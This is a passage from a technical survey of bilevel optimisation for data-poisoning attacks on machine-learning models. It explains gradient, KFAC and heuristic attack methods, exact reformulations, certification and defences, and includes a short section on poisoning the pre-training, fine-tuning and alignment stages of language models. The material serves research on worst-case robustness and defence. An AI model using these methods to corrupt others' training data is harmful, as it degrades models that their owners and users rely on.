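After ten steps the part from w is almost exact, but the total has the wrong sign and keeps it until step 173. A larger step size helps only a little, because training diverges in w if η is above 0.5. The curvature of real networks also differs greatly between directions, so a short unrolling mostly captures how the learner responds in the steep directions.

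This error matters less if the learner stops early. Unrolling is exact for a learner that takes the same number of steps from the same starting weights, and such a learner would hardly move along the flat directions either. But attackers usually unroll far fewer steps than the learner takes.

Unrolling also uses a lot of memory, because differentiating the steps in reverse order requires the weights at every step. For a network with 10 million weights and 1,000 steps, the stored weights take up about 40 gigabytes. In 2017, Muñoz-González and co-authors reduced the storage with back-gradient optimisation, which recovers the earlier weights by running training backwards. In the one-weight example, each forward step multiplies the weight by 0.6 and adds 0.2, so the backward step subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.6. But the division also magnifies rounding errors, by a factor of more than 100 billion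 over 50 steps.

Back-gradient optimisation made it practical to compute attacks on small networks, but according to *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), these attacks lowered the networks' accuracy by less than 1 per cent.

MetaPoison (2020) addresses the problem of multiple solutions. According to *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022), it essentially unrolls the training of several models and averages the results. This makes the injected points depend less on one model's random starting weights. MetaPoison is designed to make the model misclassify particular examples, so its success rates are not comparable with losses of overall accuracy.

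An attacker can also save training steps with a warm start, beginning each round from the previous round's weights. This works well when the data have changed only slightly. Grazzi and colleagues prove, under a contraction assumption, that methods without warm starts can be nearly as efficient in theory, although they found that warm starts could help in a poisoning experiment. For a network, a warm start is also risky because the attacker keeps following one solution, while the real learner, training from scratch, may reach another.

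### Approximating the inverse

The attacker can instead keep the implicit formula and approximate the vector v that solves Hv = g, where g is the gradient of the harm with respect to the weights. The attack gradient is then −Mᵀv, as before. One method is to truncate the Neumann series,

v = η[g + (I − ηH)g + (I − ηH)²g + …],

which converges if η is small enough and H has positive curvature in every direction. Truncating it after k terms gives exactly the figures in the table above for k steps. Liao, Dangel and Yu (2026), in *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients*, derive this connection, which holds when unrolled training starts at the solution. The series has the same trouble with flat directions as unrolling, but it needs only the final weights. Some methods keep just the first term, which amounts to ignoring curvature altogether.

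The conjugate gradient method also multiplies H by one vector at a time, but uses the results of previous steps to choose each new one. In the two-weight example, it gives an attack gradient of 0.97 after one step and exactly −0.5 after two. It finishes in two steps because H has only two different curvatures. A network has a huge number, so the attacker has to stop long before the calculation is complete. The method can also fail if H has negative curvature in some direction, which can easily happen when training stops early.

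A common way to deal with flat or singular directions is damping, which adds a small constant to all the curvatures before inverting them. This stabilises the calculation but shrinks the estimated response in the directions where the learner responds most. With a damping constant of 0.1, the two-weight example gives an attack gradient of 0.20, so the sign is wrong again.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) replaces H with a matrix that is easier to invert. A network layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. KFAC approximates this block by combining two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert their combination.

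KFAC loses accuracy by ignoring interactions between layers. It also leaves out the part of the Hessian that comes from the network's own curvature, which guarantees that the result has no negative curvature but makes it less accurate. Within a layer, it replaces an average of products with a product of averages. For example, if the two factors that determine a weight's curvature are 3 and 1 for one training example and 1 and 3 for another, the true average is 3, but KFAC gives 4. In practice, KFAC also needs damping.

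Liao and colleagues compared the approximations on linear regression with 100 random training examples, where they could compute the exact inverse. The table gives the relative error of each approximate inverse after it is multiplied by the single factor that fits best.

| Method | 10 weights | 100 weights | 500 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curvature | 17% | 39% | 49% |
| Neumann series, 20 terms | 2.2% | 4.5% | 24% |
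| Conjugate gradients, 10 steps | 0.06% | 0.09% | 7.8% |
| KFAC | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The iterative methods become less accurate as the number of weights grows, while KFAC does not. But the test favours KFAC, because in linear regression its structure matches the Hessian exactly, leaving only small errors from sources such as sampling. Even so, ten steps of conjugate gradients were more accurate than KFAC with 10 or 100 weights. The experiment provides good evidence about the weakness of short iterative calculations, but little evidence about KFAC's accuracy for a deep network.

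### Updating the data and the model together

Retraining the learner fully after every change to the data is slow, so an attacker may prefer to alternate between updating the data and updating the learner's weights. The simplest version, gradient descent ascent, moves the data up the gradient of the attacker's loss and the weights down the gradient of the learner's loss. It fails here because the injected data do not appear directly in the attacker's loss, so the gradient with respect to them is zero.

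Lu and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). The attacker follows the total derivative, which includes the learner's response through H, while the learner continues ordinary training. Because the weights are still changing, the implicit formula is only approximate at each step. The approximation is useful only if the learner keeps up with the attacker, so the learner usually takes several steps for each attacker step.

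Lu and colleagues also changed what the attacker optimises. Many earlier attacks produced one injected point at a time, which takes too long for a large data set. They instead trained a second network to generate the points, so that it could produce tens of thousands in one pass. They report that the attack was much more effective than earlier ones and at least ten times as fast. The attacker can use only points that the generator can produce, which may exclude the best attack.

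### Matching gradients

Geiping et al. (2021) introduced gradient matching for targeted attacks. The attacker takes a model trained on clean data, keeps its weights fixed, and works out which change in the weights would serve the attack. The attacker then searches for training data whose gradient would push the weights in that direction. Each step uses the derivatives of the fixed model, so the attacker does not need to model retraining or compute a matrix inverse.

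The weakness of this method is that an injected point that matches the desired gradient well at the clean weights may not produce a harmful model once training finishes. In the one-weight example, the learner chooses a weight of 0.5 without an attack, and the gradient that would raise the clean loss has size 1 there. The injected point (x, −1) contributes x² + 2x to the training gradient, so the closest match is x = 0.414. After retraining, the clean loss is 0.53, about half of the 1.00 that the best attack achieves. If the attacker compares only the directions of the gradients, every positive x matches equally well.

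With more weights, the direction contains more information, and a targeted attacker may need to change the model only slightly. The example is therefore a reason for caution when using gradient matching to estimate the greatest possible harm, but it does not show that the method is weak in general.

### The 2026 comparison on poisoning

Between 2017 and 2022, researchers showed that they could compute poisoning attacks on neural networks, but left open whether better curvature estimates would strengthen them. Liao and colleagues tested this by replacing the Hessian calculation in TGDA with KFAC. They injected points equal to 3 per cent of the training data, then retrained the learner on the poisoned set.

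The models were logistic regression and a multi-layer perceptron (a fully connected network) on handwritten digits from MNIST, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives averages over five runs, with accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss, Hessian | Loss, KFAC | Loss, flipped labels | Hours, Hessian | Hours, KFAC |
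|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.3% | 2.8 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Perceptron | 98.0% | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.05 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Convolutional network | 64.3% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 6.2 |

KFAC made the attacks stronger and faster on all three models. It saved the most time on the convolutional network, where the attack took less than a third as long with it. BOME, a competing method that rewrites the two levels as one problem, took about as long as KFAC but lowered the models' accuracy by only 1.6 to 2.2 points.

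A plausible explanation for why KFAC does better than the Hessian it approximates is that the Hessian version also has to approximate the inverse, and the Hessian of a partly trained network may have negative curvature, which KFAC's substitute never has. This has not been established, because the experiment measured the final loss of accuracy and not the error in the attack gradient. KFAC might lead the search to a better local maximum without giving a more accurate derivative.

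Liao and colleagues suggest that more complex models are less vulnerable, since the two networks lost less accuracy than logistic regression. The data only partly support this. The convolutional network was trained on different images, so only the perceptron and logistic regression are directly comparable. The perceptron lost fewer percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate tripled, from 2 to 6 per cent, while that of logistic regression rose by about 70 per cent.

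The convolutional network is also weak by current standards. In another of their experiments, a larger network, ResNet-18, reached 92 per cent accuracy on the same photographs without an attack. They did not report results for the poisoning attack on ResNet-18, so it is unclear whether KFAC would help as much against a more accurate model. The learner also did not screen its data for suspicious points.

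### Whether simpler attacks are good enough

Cinà and colleagues argue that attackers of linear classifiers might do better to skip the bilevel problem, since approximating it takes so much work. Their heuristic, Beta Poisoning, places points labelled as one class where examples of the other class are most common, so that no straight boundary can separate the training data. The attacker needs a sample of similar data, but not the learner's training set or parameters, and never retrains the model.

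In tests on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with training sets of 400 and 300 images respectively, the heuristic usually reduced the accuracy of support vector machines and logistic regression by about as much as bilevel attacks did. It sometimes reduced accuracy by more when the learner was weakly regularised. The next table gives the time needed to create the points that make up 20 per cent of the final training set. The ranges cover different pairs of classes and penalties.

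| Data and classifier | Bilevel attack, seconds | Heuristic, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, support vector machine | 123–168 | 11 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 261–460 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, support vector machine | 40–116 | 6–7 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 6,386–17,789 | 7–9 |

The bilevel attack on logistic regression took between two and five hours on the photographs, while the heuristic took less than ten seconds. This is a strong reason to use the heuristic for a quick estimate of how much an attack could degrade a linear classifier.

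It is a weaker case against the bilevel model itself. Cinà and colleagues describe the slower attacks as solving the bilevel problem exactly, but those attacks use gradient ascent, which may stop at a local maximum, so a heuristic can match them without being close to the true worst case. Their two-dimensional illustration shows that the heuristic and the bilevel objective favour quite different places for the injected point. The experiments were also small, and most had only two classes.

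In the one-weight example, the only clean point is at x = 1, so the heuristic would put the mislabelled point there. This is the best attack when x must lie between −1 and 1, and the heuristic finds it immediately, while gradient ascent can get stuck at x = −1. But if x can go up to 3, the best attack is at x = 2.73, with a clean loss of 1.40. The heuristic would stay at x = 1, where the clean loss is 1.00, because it ignores the extra influence that a distant point can have.

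In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) also observed that the heuristic's points lie close together, near the average of the class they are meant to disrupt. They tested four defences based on this pattern, with 20 per cent of the data poisoned. Two identified every injected point in MNIST and CIFAR-10 without flagging any clean ones. One flags points that are unusually close to their neighbours, and the other flags points too close to the average of the opposite class. On the harder CIFAR-100 data set, both correctly classified 99.4 per cent of points as clean or poisoned.

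The perfect scores depend on settings that Gulciftci and Gursoy chose to give each defence its highest accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisoned. When they varied the distance limits, a limit that was too low left injected points undetected and one that was too high caused clean ones to be flagged. A real defender would have to choose the limit without knowing which points are poisoned. The weakest of the four defences, which compares the labels of near and more distant neighbours, flagged almost as many clean points as poisoned ones on MNIST.

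They leave attacks designed to avoid the defences to future work. An attacker could spread out the injected points, though this would probably do less damage, and the heuristic offers no way to decide how far to spread them. A bilevel model can include this trade-off in the upper level, as the stealthy attacks on regression did. It also lets an analyst change the learner, the limits on the data or the attacker's goal without inventing a new heuristic each time.

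Results for neural networks do not settle the dispute either. The poisoning comparison favours the bilevel approach over one simple alternative, flipping labels, which barely affected either network. But an experiment by Liao and colleagues on unlearnable examples points against the bilevel approach. Unlearnable examples are training images altered slightly so that a model trained on them performs badly on normal images. People might use them to stop others from training on their photographs.

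In this experiment, the attacker altered the CIFAR-10 training images using a small convolutional network as a substitute for the learner. The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the altered images. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Method | Accuracy of ResNet-18 | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.4% | – |
| Bilevel, conjugate gradients | 78.2% | 11.5 |
| Bilevel, KFAC | 42.3% | 3.8 |
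| Error minimisation | 32.7% | under 0.5 |

Error minimisation alters the images to reduce the training loss, leaving the model little to learn from them. Liao and colleagues class it as a non-bilevel method, and it was stronger than the best bilevel attack and at least seven times as fast. They accept that direct methods like this may remain preferable in some large problems. The large gap between the two bilevel attacks also shows that an attack can be weak because of the approximation it uses rather than because the learner is safe.

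A defender who wants a worst-case estimate should therefore try both heuristic and gradient-based attacks and use the most harmful result. A heuristic attack can also be a good starting point for gradient ascent, just as a direct attack can be for a hybrid attacker.

### Language models

Language models make the approximation problem harder because they have many more parameters and are trained in several stages. In their survey of poisoning in deep learning, Zhao and colleagues list pre-training on general text, fine-tuning for particular uses, and alignment with human preferences. An attacker can try to poison any of these stages. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2025 that systematic research on these risks was still limited.

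In a bilevel model of this process, the lower level is a sequence of training problems, and an attacker who poisons the first has to anticipate the effect of the others. As a rough illustration, suppose poisoned training has shifted both weights in the two-weight example, and the learner then takes ten steps on clean data. Only 0.6 per cent of the shift in w remains, compared with 96 per cent of the shift in u. Later training quickly removes changes in steep directions but hardly affects those in flat ones, which are also the changes that truncated gradients estimate worst.

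Liao and colleagues (2026) included a language model in a bilevel problem to reduce the effect of bad data. They used BERT, a text classifier with 110 million parameters. The upper level chose a weight for each training example so that the trained model would do well on a small clean data set. This is close to the reverse of poisoning, since it uses the same kind of gradient to find harmful examples and reduce their influence.

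On three text data sets with unreliable labels, the method with KFAC raised accuracy by about 3, 3 and 9 percentage points when it trained the whole model. It took about 2,000 seconds, while conjugate gradients took about 4,600. However, training only the last layer gave better results on all three data sets. On the question-classification data set, accuracy was 78 per cent with the last layer alone and 64 per cent with the full model. Liao and colleagues suggest that a smaller lower-level problem makes the gradient more stable. The lower level took only ten training steps between updates to the weights on the examples, so the bilevel solution was still approximate.

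They also used KFAC to choose weights for different texts while adapting RoBERTa, a similar model, to specialist subjects. Most improvements over the previous best methods were around one percentage point or less.

In their 2025 study of secret prompts and responses, Bouaziz and colleagues used larger models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their method of choosing texts, described earlier, is a form of gradient matching. It suits their goal because the data owner needs the model to learn one detectable response, not to perform as badly as possible.

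These studies show that bilevel gradients can be used on models of around 100 million parameters and that gradient matching works on models more than ten times as large. Neither is a bilevel attack designed to maximise general harm to a large language model. Such an attack would need much more computation than a single influence calculation, which earlier researchers have carried out on large language models with KFAC. An influence calculation can use one trained model, whereas a bilevel attack needs a new approximate inverse each time the attacker changes the data.

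## Rewriting the two problems as one

Gradient methods and heuristics both return an attack, but they give no evidence about whether a more damaging one exists. Researchers who want such evidence replace the lower-level problem with the learner's optimality conditions, which they add to the attacker's problem as constraints instead of differentiating them. A single solver then chooses the data and the learner's parameters together.

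In the one-weight example, the learner's optimality condition is (2 + x²)w = 1 − x. The single-level reformulation is therefore:

maximise (w − 1)² over x and w,

subject to: (2 + x²)w = 1 − x and −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

The solver now treats the weight w as another variable. Intermediate pairs (x, w) may violate the equation as long as the final pair satisfies it, so the solver doesn't have to retrain the learner after every step.

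### When the rewritten problem has the same answer

If the learner has a smooth convex objective and no constraints, the gradient of the objective is zero at its minimisers and nowhere else, so the reformulation is exact. This is the case for ridge regression and logistic regression with a squared penalty. If the learner has several minimisers, the solver picks the one that is best for the attacker, so the reformulation gives the optimistic version of the problem.

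For a convex learner with constraints, the KKT conditions replace the single equation, and the reformulation is exact only if the constraints meet a constraint qualification. A common one, Slater's condition, requires some point to satisfy every inequality strictly. Zemkoho and Zhou (2020), in *Theoretical and numerical comparison of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker and value function reformulations*, give an example where it fails. The leader chooses x to minimise (x − 1)² + y², and the follower chooses y to minimise x²y, subject to y² ≤ 0. The follower can only choose y = 0, so the leader's best choice is x = 1, which gives an objective value of 0. But the KKT conditions require x² + 2μy = 0, where μ is the multiplier, and at y = 0 this holds only if x = 0. The rewritten problem therefore excludes the correct solution and gives an objective value of 1. Writing the follower's constraint as y = 0 would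 fix this.

Multipliers can also create false local optima. *KKT Reformulations for Single Leader and Multi-Follower Games* (Chaipunya, Thirumulanathan and Dutta, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the followers' problems are convex and satisfy Slater's condition. A local optimum of the single-level problem is also one of the bilevel problem if it remains locally optimal for every valid choice of multipliers, but this is hard to check. False local optima matter because many solvers return only local optima. They do not arise in this way when the learner has no constraints, because there are then no multipliers.

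A non-convex learner causes more serious trouble because the slope of its training loss is also zero at saddle points, maxima and poor local minima. For the tiny network that predicts abx, for example, the slope is zero at a = b = 0 whatever the data. A single-level solver could return this point with a clean loss of 1 without injecting any harmful data, although training from random weights would almost never end there.

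*Directional first order approach for a class of bilevel programs* (Bai, Yao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known example by the economist James Mirrlees. The leader minimises (x − 2)² + (y − 1)², which is smallest at x = 2 and y = 1. The follower's objective has two local minima, one near y = 1 and one near y = −1. The first is lower when x is below 1 and the second when x is above 1, so the follower's choice jumps from near 1 to near −1 as x passes 1. The leader's best choice is x = 1 with y = 0.957, which gives an objective value of about 1. The rewritten problem gives x = 1.99 and y = 0.895, with a value of about 0.01. But this y is only a local minimum for the follower, who would actually choose y = −0.98, leaving the leader with a value of 3.9.

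The true optimum is not a stationary point of the rewritten problem. Bai and colleagues recover it by adding the constraints x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 0.5, which confine the search to a region where the follower's condition matches its actual reply. They also prove general conditions under which such a one-sided restriction works. To use one, the analyst needs to know something about where the reply jumps.

For a smooth learner without constraints, the reformulation can overestimate the true worst case but cannot underestimate it. Every minimum is a stationary point, so the reformulation can add possible training outcomes but removes none. Any proven upper bound on its maximum therefore also applies to a learner that reaches a minimum, though it does not cover a network whose training stops early.

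Another reformulation does not require convexity. Let V(P) be the lowest value of the learner's objective over all w when the injected data are P. The constraint L(D ∪ P, w) ≤ V(P) then holds only for true minimisers. However, V usually has no explicit formula and may not be differentiable everywhere. Zemkoho and Zhou applied a Newton-type method to each reformulation on standard bilevel test problems, none of which were attacks on learners. The version with V generally performed better, although neither had a clear theoretical advantage.

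### Products of data and weights

Ridge regression has a convex objective, but its optimality condition still gives the attacker a non-convex problem. Let N be the number of clean and injected points together. With an averaged squared error and the penalty λ‖w‖², the condition is

(1/N) [Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ + Σₖ (w·xₖ − yₖ)xₖ] + λw = 0,

where i runs over the clean points and k over the injected ones. The first sum is linear in w, because the clean data are known. The second multiplies the unknown weights by the unknown features twice.

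In the one-weight example, this produces the term x²w. A solver can introduce a variable s = xw and write the condition as 2w + xs + x − 1 = 0, which leaves only products of two variables. With several features, each injected point adds two such products per feature, so 60 points with 50 features give 6,000 products. Fixing either the data or the weights would make each product linear, but the attacker has to choose both.

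### Proving that no worse attack exists

The harm done by any permitted attack is a lower bound on the worst possible harm. The primal bound is the harm done by the best attack found so far. A dual bound is a proven upper limit on the harm any permitted attack can do. If the two bounds are equal, the best attack found is globally optimal. Otherwise, the gap between them, usually stated as a percentage of the primal bound, measures the remaining uncertainty about the worst possible harm.

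Gradient ascent produces only primal bounds. In the one-weight example, a run that stops at the local maximum x = −1 gives a primal bound of 0.111. The learner could always choose w = 0, which makes its objective 2, so the minimum of that objective is at most 2. The clean loss is one part of the objective, so it is also at most 2, which gives a simple dual bound. The gap between the two bounds is about 1,700 per cent, so the search may have missed a much worse attack.

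Branch and bound reduces the gap by dividing the search region into pieces and finding a dual bound for each. Suppose the solver replaces x² in the learner's condition with a separate variable t between 0 and 1, and drops the requirement that t = x². This relaxation allows every real reply and some impossible ones, so its maximum is a valid dual bound.

For x between −1 and 0, the relaxed weight (1 − x)/(2 + t) lies between 1/3 and 1, so the clean loss is at most 0.444. The attack at x = 0.5 gives a clean loss of 0.605, so the solver can discard the left half of the interval, including the local maximum at x = −1. For x between 0 and 1, the relaxed weight lies between 0 and 1/2, so the clean loss is at most 1. The attack at x = 1 reaches this bound, so no permitted point does more harm.

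Larger problems need a relaxation for every product of variables, and the relaxation is tighter when the variables have narrower ranges. The standard choice, McCormick's inequalities, gives the tightest convex relaxation of a product within given ranges. If two variables both equal 0.5 but may range from 0 to 1, the inequalities allow their product to be anything from 0 to 0.5. If the variables may range only from 0.4 to 0.6, the product must lie between 0.24 and 0.26. The learner's weights usually have no limits in the original problem, and much of the work on exact attacks is therefore devoted to finding limits for them.

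### Linear and ridge regression

A single-level reformulation produces a dual bound only if the solver searches globally. Şuvak, Anjos and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, rewrote an attack on linear regression as one problem and gave it to a commercial solver. One version chooses all the injected points at once, and another chooses a few at a time. On two realistic data sets, their attacks did more harm than those of a benchmark algorithm. According to Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks Against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, these solutions were only locally optimal but beat gradient-based attacks in almost all cases.

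Guedes-Ayala and colleagues extended the model to categorical features, such as the neighbourhood of a house. Regression software usually turns such a feature into one column per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. Earlier attacks either left these columns unchanged or treated them as ordinary numbers and rounded the results. The extended model instead uses binary variables that must add up to 1 for each categorical feature. Linear constraints can exactly replace products of two binary variables, but products of continuous features and weights remain.

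They also derive limits on the learner's weights from the idea that injected points can move a ridge fit only a limited distance from the clean one. The published limit needs correcting because its proof assumes that σ/(σ² + λ), where σ is a singular value of the data matrix, is largest when σ is smallest, which is false for σ below √λ. With two or more categorical features encoded as described, the smallest singular value is zero, and the limit in the proof would force every weight to be zero. The largest possible value of the ratio, 1/(2√λ), gives a looser limit that is always valid.

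The commercial solver Gurobi found a global optimum only for a toy problem, with one injected point and at most two features of each type. With three injected points, it improved its solutions slowly, and they were no better than those found by optimising the numerical features locally. On data sets of the size used in earlier work, it made no progress beyond its first relaxation.

For realistic problems, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues therefore used a heuristic that first optimises the numerical features in batches, treating the other injected points as fixed training data. Then, for each injected point, it tries the categories with the largest weights and those with the smallest, and chooses whichever set moves the prediction further from the point's label. It refits the learner, keeps the change if the harm has increased, and finally optimises the numerical features again.

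They compared the heuristic with the batch method of Şuvak and co-authors on house-price and healthcare data, using 300 training examples and budgets of 4 to 20 per cent. With all the features included, the learner's test error was 4 to 6 per cent higher under the heuristic than under the batch method for house prices, and 1 to 4 per cent higher for healthcare. The heuristic took less than twice as long. When they reduced the house-price learner's penalty to λ = 0.1, the difference in test error rose to between 11 and 31 per cent, so the heuristic's advantage depends on the penalty.

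The categories may not explain all of this gain. In a separate comparison on the house-price data, the new way of optimising numerical features in batches by itself raised the training error by 2 to 6 per cent, while the full heuristic raised it by 5 to 9 per cent. On the healthcare data, which have only three numerical features, the new batch method made almost no difference, so nearly all of the gain there probably came from the categories. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how close any of these attacks is to the optimum.

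### Logistic regression and the remaining gaps

Costa and colleagues tried to measure that distance for logistic regression. For each training point, the learner's optimality condition contains the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. This probability is an S-shaped function of the point's score, which makes the condition nonconvex. The direct reformulation has one such function for every clean and injected point.

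They remove the curves with a convex conjugate, a second function that one can derive from any convex loss. Let θ be a point's score, with its sign chosen so that a positive θ means a wrong prediction. The loss is φ(θ) = log(1 + e^θ), and its conjugate is φ*(α) = α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α), for α between 0 and 1. The quantity

φ(θ) + φ*(α) − αθ

is never negative, and it is zero only when α is exactly the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. At θ = 0, for example, it is zero if α = 0.5 but 0.08 if α = 0.7.

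The solver can therefore treat each α as a free variable and require the sum of these quantities over all the points to be at most zero. None of them can be negative, so they must all be zero, and every α must have its correct value. The sum still contains the products αθ, but the learner's optimality condition implies that they add up to −2λ‖w‖². Substituting this leaves a single convex inequality. Another change of variables, which replaces each injected feature with its product with α, makes the optimality condition linear. The attacker's objective becomes concave, which a solver needs for maximisation. The only remaining non-convex constraints are products involving the injected points, so more clean data no longer adds non-convex terms.

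Costa and colleagues tested attacks on eight data sets, with budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20 per cent of the clean training data. They trained on 30 per cent of each data set and tested on the rest. They measured the damage by solving the direct reformulation locally from five random starting points and averaging the results over five splits of the data. They ran the global solver SCIP for an hour on one split to find dual bounds. The table gives the accuracy lost to the local attacks, in percentage points, and the gaps that remained after the hour. For the convex form, it gives the better of two runs with different limits on the variables.

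| Data | Accuracy lost, 5% budget | Accuracy lost, 20% budget | Gap, direct form, 5% budget | Gap, convex form, 5% budget | Gap, convex form, 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.4 | 9.9 | 227.1% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| Stock market | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 16.4% |
| Glass types | 1.5 | 17.1 | 39.2% | 9.0% | 27.8% |
| Colleges | 14.4 | 18.5 | 66.4% | 23.1% | 27.2% |
| Orange juice brands | 3.5 | 9.3 | 55.3% | 19.9% | 31.6% |
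| Banknotes | 13.2 | 28.7 | 42.9% | 18.4% | 25.7% |
| Radar | 2.7 | 9.9 | 45.6% | 18.3% | 23.5% |
| Spam | 26.0 | 26.7 | 10.0% | 6.0% | 12.4% |

The largest loss of accuracy was 29 percentage points, on the banknote data. The attacks took less than a second to compute on average, except on the spam data. The stock-market model lost almost no accuracy, but it was right only 51 per cent of the time before the attack.

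None of the 128 global runs proved that an attack was optimal. For the convex form, the gaps ranged from 4.2 to 78.3 per cent across all budgets. On the breast-cancer data with a 5 per cent budget, the best attack found has a clean training loss of 45.6 and the proven upper limit is 73.8, so the worst case lies between them. The gaps are in the training loss that the attacker maximises, not in accuracy. On the spam data, the local attacks' average loss rose from about 908 to 998 as the budget grew from 5 to 20 per cent, while accuracy hardly changed.

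The direct form did worse than its gaps suggest. Costa and colleagues computed a dual bound without a solver, using much the same argument as the bound of 2 in the one-weight example. A logistic regression with all its weights at zero has a loss of log 2 on every point, so the clean loss after training cannot exceed N log 2. In an hour, SCIP never improved on a slightly refined version of this bound with the direct form, but did so in every case with the convex form, although sometimes only by a little. The bound also explains the small gap for the stock market, because a model that is already close to guessing has a loss near log 2 per point before any attack.

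It is unclear whether the gaps remain because much stronger attacks exist or because the dual bounds are too loose, though loose bounds are probably at least part of the reason. Extra calculations narrowed the possible range of the weights considerably, but the wrong-class probabilities of the injected points could still lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1, so the relaxations of their products remained weak. The global search also found few stronger attacks. On the spam data, its best losses were 913 and 999 at the smallest and largest budgets, close to the local search's averages.

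The dual bounds are not fully rigorous either. Some of the limits on the variables are accurate only to the tolerance of the local solver that computed them, and the convex form keeps each α slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The resulting errors should be tiny compared with the gaps, but a formal guarantee would have to account for them.

### Guarantees for individual predictions

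A defender may not need to close the gap. If the dual bound shows that the score for a particular prediction cannot cross the decision boundary, no permitted attack can change that prediction.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) applies this to an attacker who changes training labels. It replaces the training problem of a support vector machine with its KKT conditions, then rewrites every non-linear term exactly, which gives a mixed-integer linear program. In the earlier example of a learner whose weight may not exceed 0.4, a binary variable could replace the condition μ(w − 0.4) = 0 by forcing either the multiplier μ to be zero or the weight to be at its limit. This requires an upper limit on μ, so bounding the variables matters here too.

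*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the same approach for attacks on the data themselves, but replaces the attacker's possible changes with limits on how much each entry of the kernel can change. This makes the problem easier to solve, but the limits also allow changes that no real attack could produce, so the method may fail to certify some predictions that are safe.

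For learners trained by gradient descent, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) encodes the training steps themselves as constraints, so it does not need to assume that training reaches a minimum. If the solver runs out of time, its final dual bound is still a valid guarantee, though it may be too weak to be useful. The experiments used smaller data sets than earlier certification work, and the existing approximate methods could not certify any test predictions on these data sets.

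### Attacks that aim at chosen parameters

The name "KKT attack" usually refers to a method by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, first circulated in 2018, rather than to a single-level reformulation. The attacker chooses harmful target parameters, called decoy parameters, and then looks for data that approximately satisfy the learner's optimality conditions at those parameters. Costa and colleagues point out that this does not search over all the models the learner might reach.

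Fixing the parameters makes the search for data much easier. In the one-weight example, the learner's condition becomes an equation in x alone. An attacker who aims for w = 0.3 can achieve it exactly, but the clean loss is then only 0.49, less than half of what the attacker could achieve by aiming for w = 0. The choice of target therefore limits how harmful the attack can be, and a single injected point cannot produce some targets, such as w = −1.

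Mei and Zhu also let the attacker aim at particular parameters, but they use the optimality conditions to solve for the data and the learned model together. In a test on spam data, they made up a set of target weights and found poisoned data that produced weights close to the target. The test showed that the method could reach a target, but did not prove that it had found the smallest change needed.

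In 2021, Suya and co-authors studied how many points an attacker must inject to reach a given target. According to Costa and colleagues, the 2021 paper derives a lower bound on this number and presents an attack that, under certain assumptions, converges to any attainable target as the budget grows.

The one-weight example shows, through a different calculation from theirs, why such a lower bound exists. For the learner to choose w = −1, the injected points' contributions must add up to 3 to cancel the combined pull of the clean point and the penalty at that weight. A point (x, −1) contributes x − x², which is at most 0.25, so the attacker needs at least 12 points, and 12 copies of (0.5, −1) are enough.

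This bound applies to one target model, while the dual bounds of Costa and colleagues apply to every model that a given budget can produce. In a learner with many weights, a different model may do as much harm with fewer injected points. To prove that a budget is safe this way, a defender would need a lower bound for every model harmful enough to matter.

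## Attacks on inputs rather than training data

An evasion attacker acts after the learner has trained. If the model is fixed, the attacker's problem has a single level, unlike in poisoning. The problem has a second level if the learner anticipates the attack when it trains, if the attacker first chooses something that shapes a later attack, or if the learner fits its model to the altered inputs.

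### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose a spam filter scores a message with feature x as wx, and spam should score 1. Spam normally has x = 1. A spammer who knows w can lower x to reduce the score, but this makes the message less effective by 2(x − 1)². The spammer therefore minimises wx + 2(x − 1)² by choosing x = 1 − w/4. In ordinary evasion, w is fixed. If w = 1, the spammer chooses x = 0.75 and the score falls to 0.75.

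Suppose the learner chooses w, and half of future spam will be altered in this way. The learner's loss is (w − 1)² on an unaltered message plus (wx − 1)² on an altered one. The table compares three ways of choosing w.

| Learner | Weight w | Spammer's x | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the spammer | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.0625 |
| Retrains after each change until both sides settle | 1.134 | 0.716 | 0.0531 |
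| Anticipates the spammer's reply | 1.093 | 0.727 | 0.0509 |

The learner that retrains treats the current x as fixed and raises w to compensate. The learner that anticipates the spammer's reply raises w less, because a higher weight would make the spammer alter messages more. Here the defender is the leader and, like the leading firm in Stackelberg's market, it does better because it accounts for the follower's response when it chooses.

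### A classifier that anticipates spammers

Brückner and Scheffer proposed a learner-first model of this kind in 2011. According to *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2024), they objected to zero-sum models because an attacker's aims may not be the exact opposite of the learner's. For example, a fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while a filter is meant to sort email correctly.

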